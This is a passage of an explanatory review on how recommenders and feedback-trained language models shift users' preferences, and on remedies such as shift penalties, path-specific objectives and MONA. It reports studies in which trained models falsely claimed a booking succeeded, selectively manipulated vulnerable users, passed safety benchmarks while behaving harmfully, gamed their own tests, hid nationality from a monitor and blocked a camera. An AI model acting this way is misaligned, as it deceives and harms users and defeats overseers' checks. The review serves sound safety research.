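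Other experiments have found no effect or the opposite one. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) cites survey experiments by Guess and Coppock in which exposure to opposing views did not backfire. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail's result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, where news from the other side reduced affective polarisation (hostility towards political opponents). *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reviews a UK experiment in which people discussed immigration over Zoom, and like-minded groups ended up more polarised than mixed ones.

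The larger experiments also give the rule little support. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. Cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third increased exposure to opposing sources but had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group with unaltered feeds or to one of five algorithms that changed their feeds on three platforms for up to six months. One algorithm, which added news from 95 credible and ideologically diverse outlets, reduced affective polarisation. This result is weaker evidence about opposing content, since the added news came from across the political spectrum.

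On average, then, opposing content does not reliably polarise people, and sometimes it makes them less polarised. The effect may depend on the circumstances. *Perspective-taking* describes an experiment in which opposing views increased disagreement when they came from experts, but not from celebrities. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) calls the field evidence mixed and proposes that exposure to the other side reduces divisions in populations where contact draws people together and deepens them where it drives people apart.

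A recommender could still tamper with users when the average effect is near zero, because it can treat each user differently. If opposing posts provoke some users and leave others unmoved, an agent that can tell them apart can show those posts only to the first group, just as the simulated agent left the centrist alone. It could also use a different kind of content. But the effect has to be large and lasting enough to make up for the lost clicks. The field experiments don't settle whether it is, because they measured attitudes after weeks or months, while the simulated agent's reward depends on how much one article changes the chance of a click on the next.

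## Simulation: predicting and limiting the preference shifts a system would cause

A predictive model of users helps a recommender exploit them, but designers could also use one to forecast how a recommender would change people before deploying it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model of how preferences change, used it to estimate the influence an untried recommender would have, and then trained recommenders with a penalty for that influence.

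### Inferring preferences from choices

At each step a recommender shows the user a slate, a selection of items, and the user picks one. The service's log records slates and picks but not the preferences behind them. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a choice model, a fixed rule that links preferences to picks. If vectors u and x describe the user's preferences and an item, the item's value to the user is uᵀx, and

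P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) · exp(β · uᵀx).

A larger β means the user more reliably picks what they value most. Without a rule like this, the log is ambiguous, because a user who mostly picks sport may like it a lot and choose carelessly, or like it slightly and choose carefully.

A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, estimates the user's preferences at the next step from the slates and picks so far. The choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the log. The log doesn't record preferences, but the network learns how they change because this helps it predict later picks.

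To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designers run a loop.

1. The network estimates a simulated user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new recommender chooses a slate.
3. The choice model draws a pick from the slate.
4. The slate and the pick join the history, and the loop starts again.

Averaging over many simulated histories gives the expected path of preferences. A forecast that starts from today's users misses the preference shifts that earlier recommenders have already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, so they can simulate how the same person's preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning.

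### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts", preference changes they trust, and treat departures from them as a reason for suspicion, rather than trying to define bad changes. The crudest is no change at all, which ignores that people change anyway. The other is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and process all the available content, with no recommender choosing for them. Since nobody can observe such a person, Carroll and colleagues approximate the natural shift by what happens under a recommender that chooses at random.

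A random feed removes the recommender's choices but still influences people. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) modeled three psychological effects: growing to like what one sees often, learning from pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and getting used to pleasures. The models behaved differently in simulation, so the "natural" path of people's preferences depends on which effect dominates. If people grow to like what they see often, for instance, a random feed may broaden their tastes.

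*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a field experiment that nearly created this baseline by replacing some users' personal preference weights with random numbers. Those users saw posts that were less popular than the ones the control group saw, because the random weights did not resemble real users' tastes. In a simulation in the same paper, the switch changed feeds most for people with extreme preferences. A random feed can therefore be unusual, especially for the users whose preference shifts might cause the most concern.

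To measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues take the items users pick under that recommender and value them twice. V_cur is their total value by the preferences users have at the time, and V_safe is their total value by the preferences those users would have had under the safe shift. The distance is

D = V_cur − V_safe.

If an item is worth 0.9 to the user the recommender has produced and 0.2 to the user natural development would have produced, that step adds 0.7. Subtracting the distances from initial and natural preferences, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives the penalised objective:

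V_cur − ν₁(V_cur − V_init) − ν₂(V_cur − V_nat)
= (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · V_cur + ν₁ · V_init + ν₂ · V_nat.

The experiments set both weights to 1/3, so the three values counted equally. The penalty therefore gives weight to preferences the person might otherwise have had.

### What the penalty achieved

In the simulated environment, items and preferences are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Users start with preferences around 130° and gradually adopt preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. They choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80°, and much more predictably near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from users at 270°. Under random recommendations, users drift towards 80°. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drives them to 270°, and a myopic one pushes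 them the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would manipulate its users.

The network was trained on 7,500 of the log's 10,000 ten-step sequences. On the rest, it predicted preferences about as well as exact inference using the simulator's true rules, even when its choice model was moderately wrong. Larger errors in the choice model worsened these predictions more, but they also worsened the predictions of users' picks, which designers could check against real data. The network also forecast preference drift under random recommendations well, but this was a fairly easy test because about 40% of the slates in the log were the ones the random recommender would have shown.

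The table shows how recommenders performed when they trained and were tested on the simulator's true users.

| Recommender | V_cur | V_init | V_nat | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without the penalty earned the most engagement, but from items that its users would originally have placed almost no value on. The penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of almost 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few commercial services would accept it willingly.

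The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the combined score, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked. Whether users are better off depends on whether the safe shifts are good standards. The penalised recommender still scores higher if the three values are weighted unequally, as long as V_init and V_nat each count for at least a fifth as much as V_cur.

Its users' picks also scored higher under their initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28). Users' preferences had shifted somewhat, but the recommender kept serving their old tastes. D is negative here, so the objective rewards this mild lock-in.

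### Errors in the learned model

A real service could not safely train a manipulative recommender on its users, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely inside the learned user model and then tested them on the true users. The penalised recommender still reached a combined score of 15.52, while the unpenalised one fell to 3.36. The next table compares the true combined scores with the learned model's estimates.

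| Long-horizon recommender | True score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained in the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained in the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model correctly ranks both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but it overrates the unpenalised ones by 2.58 and 3.81 points. It is least accurate about V_nat, the quantity that is supposed to expose manipulation. Most of the larger error comes from estimating V_nat at 1.48 when the true value is −1.83. One plausible reason is that the log contains few users whom a recommender had pushed steadily in one direction.

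Such errors matter more than random noise would, because a planner tends to pick plans whose harm its model underestimates. The penalised recommenders show a small sign of this. The one trained inside the learned model scores better under that model, although the other does better with true users. The gap between penalised and unpenalised recommenders was wide enough that the errors did not change their order, but an error of 3.81 points could reverse the order of two plans with closer scores.

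*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommender trained in a similar way, inside a learned model of user engagement. Over ten simulated turns, it earned more engagement than the language model Qwen3-235B, which did not have this training. The paper calls the user model a useful stand-in for reward but "not an oracle". The engagement scores in this test came from the simulator, so its errors could account for some of the gain, as they might for Carroll and colleagues' unpenalised recommender.

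### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

An agent penalized for shifting people's preferences may still shift them if the gain is larger than the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues instead stop counting any gain that comes from the shift. They divide the state of the world into a robust part S, which designers can safely reward, and a delicate part Z. A part of the state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for designers to rank them. A market price can be delicate because the law forbids manipulating it. The code that computes an agent's reward can also be delicate, because an agent that changes the code can escape any punishment for doing so.

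To choose an action, an agent with a path-specific objective goes through these steps.

1. It takes a default action or policy that its designers trust.
2. It predicts how Z would develop under that default.
3. For each action a that it could take, it predicts the reward with S responding to a and Z developing as in step 2.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

In the causal influence diagram for this calculation, no path leads from the action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. Farquhar and colleagues suggest carrying out step 2 by simulating a harmless policy, applying a rule for how Z usually changes, or holding Z fixed. They show that several earlier remedies fit this scheme. Present-objective scoring holds the reward function fixed, counterfactual feedback simulates a harmless policy, and decoupled approval uses a separate draw from the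 agent's own policy.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed predicts that the short path will stay blocked even after a push, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

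If the person falls in for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the open path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. In a recommender, however, it means that if a user is radicalised by accident, later recommendations may cater to the radicalised user.

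In the simulated news service described earlier, users' interests were the delicate state and their loyalty was the robust one. All three ways of predicting Z reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the harmless policy reduced it slightly more. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended.

The simulator made step 3 easy. With real people, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect that lasts more than one step unless the designers add further assumptions. Suppose a recommendation leads someone to watch a long documentary, which affects both what they click on next and their opinions. The calculation must predict their clicks as if they had watched the documentary and their opinions as if they had not, but no real person can be observed in both conditions at once.

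### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific objective does not prevent harmful side effects. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if such side effects are unlikely, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But a recommender with a path-specific objective might still radicalise a user as a side effect, if the content that most interests them given their present views is also radicalising. Carroll and colleagues' later work defines incentives for influence more broadly, and its definition could cover this case.

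A system can also still manipulate people through whatever the designers leave out of Z. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a mobile game in which an algorithm chooses a new player's opponent and profits from the player's purchases. If the opponent wins with an expensive mace, the player wrongly concludes that the mace is better than a cheaper longsword. To prevent this, the designers have the algorithm predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one, and the designers don't hold that knowledge fixed.

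In the algorithm's data, the ranking and the knowledge always change together, so a model that attributes the purchase entirely to knowledge fits the data as well as one that attributes it to the ranking. With the knowledge-based model, the algorithm predicts that the newcomer will buy the mace even with the original ranking, so it keeps choosing opponents with maces, exactly as it would if it were trying to change the ranking.

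The researchers who proposed control incentives replied that the concept covers only what an agent uses as a means to its goal, and they added "instrumental" to the name to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem goes beyond side effects, because an agent can learn to act as though it were manipulating the variable the method was supposed to protect. Better data could separate ranking from knowledge, for instance by including players who learned to use a mace without losing to one. Such data would be harder to find for opinions and factual knowledge, which people usually acquire from the same articles.

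### Penalty and path removal on one recommender

In an example from a commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post, a recommender plans a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves the site the first time they don't click on one. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but that post makes them so fond of pandas that they are certain to click on every later one.

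The table adds an invented third option, crime posts. The user has a 55% chance of clicking on each one. The posts make the user afraid to go out, but this fear does not affect their clicks. The penalised score counts the real user's clicks once and the clicks of a user with unchanged preferences twice, on the assumption that the user's preferences would not have changed naturally.

| Five posts about | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with unchanged preferences | Penalised score |
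|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.91 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 | 3.32 |
| Crime | 1.16 | 1.16 | 3.48 |

If only cats and pandas are available, an ordinary recommender shows pandas, and so does the penalised one, because the extra clicks outweigh the penalty. The penalised recommender would switch to cats only if each of its two safe-shift terms counted about 1.7 times as much as real clicks. Path removal leaves out the real user's new fondness for pandas, so it shows cats however many extra clicks pandas would bring. It works like a penalty heavy enough to remove current engagement from the objective, which happens in Carroll and colleagues' formula when ν₁ + ν₂ = 1. The two methods still differ in that case, because the formula values the items that the changed user picks, while path removal also predicts the picks from the unchanged preferences.

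Path removal is therefore the stronger safeguard against deliberate manipulation. A penalty is easier to adjust, which helps when the baseline is doubtful. A designer who suspects that a random feed poorly predicts how preferences would develop naturally can lower ν₂, but a path-specific objective depends entirely on its prediction of Z.

When crime posts are available, both methods select them. The fear these posts cause brings no extra clicks, so path removal does not alter the choice. The fear also leaves D at zero, because Carroll and colleagues' measure reflects a change in a person only through the value of the items that person picks. Preventing this kind of harm requires directly limiting how much the system changes people.

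### Limits on the change itself

The "bounded influence" constraint in Kanwal and Tran's proposal is such a limit. They compare a person's expected preferences θₜ under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where d is a measure of distance. The system may use only policies for which Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B and every Δₜ ≤ δ_max. If θ includes the person's attitude to going out, the limits can exclude the crime posts however many clicks they bring. The baseline can vary with the purpose of the system. For a tutoring program, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

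Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δₜ measures the whole gap that has built up by time t. If δ_max is 2, the formula allows a sudden jump of 2, while a drift of 0.1 per step exceeds the limit after 20 steps. Limiting speed would require a bound on how much the gap grows at each step.

The formula also compares averages. Suppose a system is equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right. The user's expected position stays in the middle, so Δₜ is zero, even though the user is certain to end up at an extreme. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would reveal the change. Kanwal and Tran present no experiments.

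Designers who can say which content is harmful can limit that harm more directly. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model how recommendations change users' interests, including their tendency to consume harmful content, and look for the policy that best balances clicks against harm once those interests have settled. In a simulation that started from real movie data, their policies balanced the two better than the baselines did. This approach avoids penalising harmless changes, but it requires designers to judge which outcomes are good or bad, which Farquhar and colleagues wanted to let them avoid.

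### Evidence from real users

All these methods rely on a model that predicts how people will respond to a recommender they have not yet used. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, tested such predictions on YouTube Music. New users answer questions about their tastes, and Google wanted to test new ways of choosing the questions without experimenting on every new user. The researchers built models of user behaviour, connected them to the service's production systems and simulated each new method. The simulations reliably predicted how the methods performed on key metrics when Google deployed them.

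This is encouraging for the forecasting step, at least over the short period in which someone joins a service. But the metrics cover only users' behaviour, which a model can predict well while misjudging the preferences behind it. Carroll and colleagues could compare their estimates with users' true preferences only because they had specified those preferences themselves. For real people, the nearest substitute would be to ask them repeatedly what they want, including some randomly assigned to a baseline feed. Neither the YouTube Music study nor the movie simulation did this, and the penalised and path-specific recommenders were tested only on simulated users.

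## Experiments with language models trained on feedback from simulated people

The recommender simulations relied on hand-written rules for how people respond and change. A language model can replace those rules because it has learned from a lot of text how people talk and react. Researchers give it a description of a person and the conversation so far, and it writes the person's next message or rates the assistant's last reply from the person's point of view. Developers can run thousands of such conversations cheaply, and no real person is at risk if the assistant behaves badly.

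A simulated user that writes messages serves as a world model of a person, and one that gives ratings serves as an overseer. The assistant can be trained against either or both.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

RLHF usually rewards a language model for one reply at a time. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes assistants passive, because a model rewarded only for its current reply has little reason to ask what the user really wants. Its method scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue.

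1. The assistant writes a reply m at turn j.
2. A simulated user with a hidden goal g continues the conversation with the assistant for up to w more turns. The training program repeats this several times.
3. A reward function R* scores each complete conversation, and the average becomes the reward for m.
4. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

In symbols, the reward for the reply is

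E[R*(conversation up to m, plus simulated later turns | g)],

and R* is approximately

task success − min(λ · number of tokens, 1) + engagement.

Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference solution, λ sets the penalty for long conversations, and another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote the program at once and added processing steps that the user didn't want. The CollabLLM model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge that saw only these replies rated the immediate program as more helpful. When the next two or three turns were simulated, the question earned a much higher reward because the user's answers led to a correct program.

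Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The table compares one trained version with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
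| Mathematics: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Documents: engagement, as judged by a model | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The largest gain was in engagement, which was part of the reward function and which only a language model judged. But in a study of 201 real people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, CollabLLM also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Looking further ahead can therefore make an assistant less sycophantic.

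Whether it also creates an incentive to manipulate depends on R*. The user's goal and the reference solution are fixed before the conversation starts, so the assistant can't improve its task score by changing what the user wants. The engagement term isn't tied to either, so a reply that starts a livelier conversation can score higher even if the user gains nothing from it.

If R* instead added up the user's ratings, the same method could reward the assistant for conditioning the user. The invented assistant from the first section gains by conditioning its user once it looks three steps ahead, which corresponds to the current reply plus two simulated turns (w = 2). Wu and colleagues found that this setting balanced performance and cost well.

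### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when the simulated user's ratings are the entire reward. They used four kinds of conversation:

- A user with a damaging habit talks to a therapy chatbot.
- A user asks an assistant to book something, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it.
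- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a question that reveals their political views.

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations per environment, each from a different starting prompt. A simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The ten best-rated conversations counted as "thumbs up" and the ten worst as "thumbs down". The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

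Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged the habits its users wanted to continue. The booking assistant falsely reported success, or cast doubt on whether the user should make the trip. In the advice conversations, the model left out the risks of the action, which made users much more likely to take it. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

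Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming", because the model mostly exploits flaws in how people already give feedback and doesn't change their values. The therapy and political conversations contain only one reply from the model, so that reply can't affect a later reward. The booking assistant's false report resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' analysis. The advice conversations come closest to user tampering, since the model's first reply affects what the user does, which affects the next rating.

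These results show what training can produce under certain conditions, but they don't measure how often this happens. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for the booking tool to fail every time, or for users to have a good experience whenever they take the harmful action. The researchers didn't test the models with real users, partly because this would have meant repeatedly deploying harmful ones.

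### Targeting a small minority

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst habits. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who give high ratings for such encouragement, with users who don't. The background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. A simple calculation shows why a small share is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains G rating points with a gameable user and loses L with anyone else, and a fraction p of users are gameable. A model that can't tell users apart gains by giving the harmful reply only if

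p · G > (1 − p) · L.

At p = 0.02, G would have to be more than 49 times L. But a model that can recognise gameable users avoids the loss, so any positive G makes targeting them worthwhile, however few there are.

The description of users as gullible might have told the model whom to target, so the researchers tried other cues in an evenly mixed population. When the groups differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target gameable users even faster. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to identify gameable users through conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with others. This fits the calculation if p is the model's estimate of the probability that a particular user is gameable, since a model that is unsure will sometimes target the wrong person.

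### What tests and safeguards missed

Selective behaviour is hard to detect with general tests. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and scores often barely changed, even for models trained only with gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which people in the US, the UK and India talk to a model about public policy, finance or health. The test measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. This could reveal manipulation that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it could still miss manipulation that targets only a small group of vulnerable people. If 2% of people are vulnerable, a random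 sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them.

Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve benchmark scores, so the model appeared safer than it was.

The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. The researchers tried filters based on a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the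 filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training hadn't included written reasoning. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model actually arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But it suggests that a monitor looking for openly harmful motives in the reasoning could miss the harmful advice.

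### Later tests with other models

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) then adapted three of the four environments and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The study measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others, and correlated this difference with model size.

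| Environment | Correlation between size and harmful exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on a harmful action | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more exploitative in the other two settings. Further experiments traced this difference to features of the environments, including the role assigned to the model and whether it had to infer a user's vulnerability from their writing. In the therapy task, the larger models got high ratings without encouraging harm, for example by improving their tone or giving more personal advice. Feedback that can reward manipulation doesn't always produce it, because a safe reply may be rated just as highly.

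Most safety benchmarks again failed to predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark. Models that scored better on it showed less exploitation in the advice task (a correlation of −0.87).

The training method also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several replies to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If a safety-trained model almost never produces a harmful reply, GRPO has little harmful behaviour to reinforce. They argue that Williams and colleagues' method provides less protection because it selects the best-rated conversations from a large pool and can pick out a rare harmful one. They also found that the protection disappeared when a model trained on replies it hadn't generated. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now deploy.

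In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a related effect when they trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

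Some of the increases are large only in relative terms. The most striking is in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The other model's disinformation rate fell on the same task.

El and Zou also tested one model's sales messages on real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it about 55.9% of the time, so in this case they predicted the human result well. But misrepresentation in those messages rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, far too little to explain the preference, so the model must have learned to persuade customers mostly by means other than false claims.

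### Rewarding one step at a time

When a model is trained over several steps, an early action could make good feedback easier to get later. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significantly greater harm than in conversations of one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training. Their result is therefore only weak evidence against the horizon theorem's prediction that long horizons can make influence worthwhile.

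MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is designed to prevent such multi-step strategies. Farquhar and colleagues published it in January 2025. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent at step i chooses the action that maximises

rᵢ + γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A MONA agent maximises

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ.

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer expects each step to be useful.

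The agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, because later rewards don't count. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, and decoupled approval is designed to address that incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
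|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Wrote tests that were easy to pass, then programs that did badly on separate, better tests | Earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests |
| A language model summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary | Encoded nationality in the summary's tone and used it | Made decisions that did not depend on nationality |
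| A grid agent pushes a block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

In the loan task, the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality and matched the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time. The agent given ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while the MONA agent scored about the maximum possible without it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but both agents' penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't. In the grid, each block added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so blocking the camera nearly doubled the reward.

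In the programming task, the reward for writing tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they checked the program, and it had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing them. Suppose that correct tests earn 0.1 whether they are thorough or easy, and that the agent's program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Ordinary training compares total rewards of 0.7 and 1.1, so it reinforces writing easy tests. At the test-writing step, MONA compares 0.1 with 0.1, so it favours neither kind. The good result therefore also depends on which kind the model tended to write before training. If a model already wrote easy tests, MONA wouldn't teach it to write thorough ones unless the overseer's approval rewarded thoroughness.

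The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the loan agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. The experiment shows that training can produce hidden reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

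### What short-sighted training gives up

Like Christiano's approval-directed agent, a MONA agent can learn only strategies whose value its overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a MONA agent would have struggled to learn AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players at the time.

The size of this loss in performance depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would get after each action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If approval reflects the best possible future, the agent is optimal. In the grid, when the researchers added random noise to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead completed the task less reliably. Looking a few steps further restored its performance, but looking too far brought back the camera trick. Even with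 a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

MONA also wouldn't have prevented the harm in Williams and colleagues' therapy and political conversations, where the model gives only one reply. It might help in the advice task by removing the reward for influencing the user's next rating, but not if either the first reply's rating or the overseer's approval favoured the same bad advice.

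As in the news simulation, leaving future effects out of the objective doesn't prevent them. *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* (2026) studies training in which developers repeatedly update the reward model using the language model's outputs. Standard training ignores how those outputs will change the reward model, much like the "ignoring" version of present-objective scoring. The language model still exploits the reward model's blind spots, and feedback on the resulting outputs reinforces the same errors. The paper's remedy is to include the language model's influence on the reward model in the calculation, in order to restrain it.

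### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer may find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. A frozen model read the agent's summary and decided on the loan, and the quality of that decision determined how much approval the summary received. The agent still optimised only one step.

The problem came back, as the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary and the frozen model's decisions varied with that tone. The agent couldn't coordinate with a future version of itself because the frozen model never changed, but it could learn how that model would respond.

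Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest source is an overseer who asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. But this is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Letting the overseer finish the task in a simulator is riskier, because the agent may nudge the overseer into completing a harmful plan. If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are similar to those in ordinary reinforcement learning.

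### Judging with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that people often rate advice by the results they expect from it, and that an assistant can raise those expectations without improving the results. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated result of the advice before they rate it.

In the main experiments, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. For example, the shopper might need a television with 8K resolution.

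1. The chatbot answers questions about the televisions.
2. A simulated shopper decides whether to buy one.
3. A world model simulates the result, such as finding out whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The simulated shopper compares the service with that of another chatbot, and training reinforces the preferred one.

The shopper's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who pays $1,250 for a suitable television when the cheapest one costs $1,000 gets a utility of 0.8.

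The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B after online training, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

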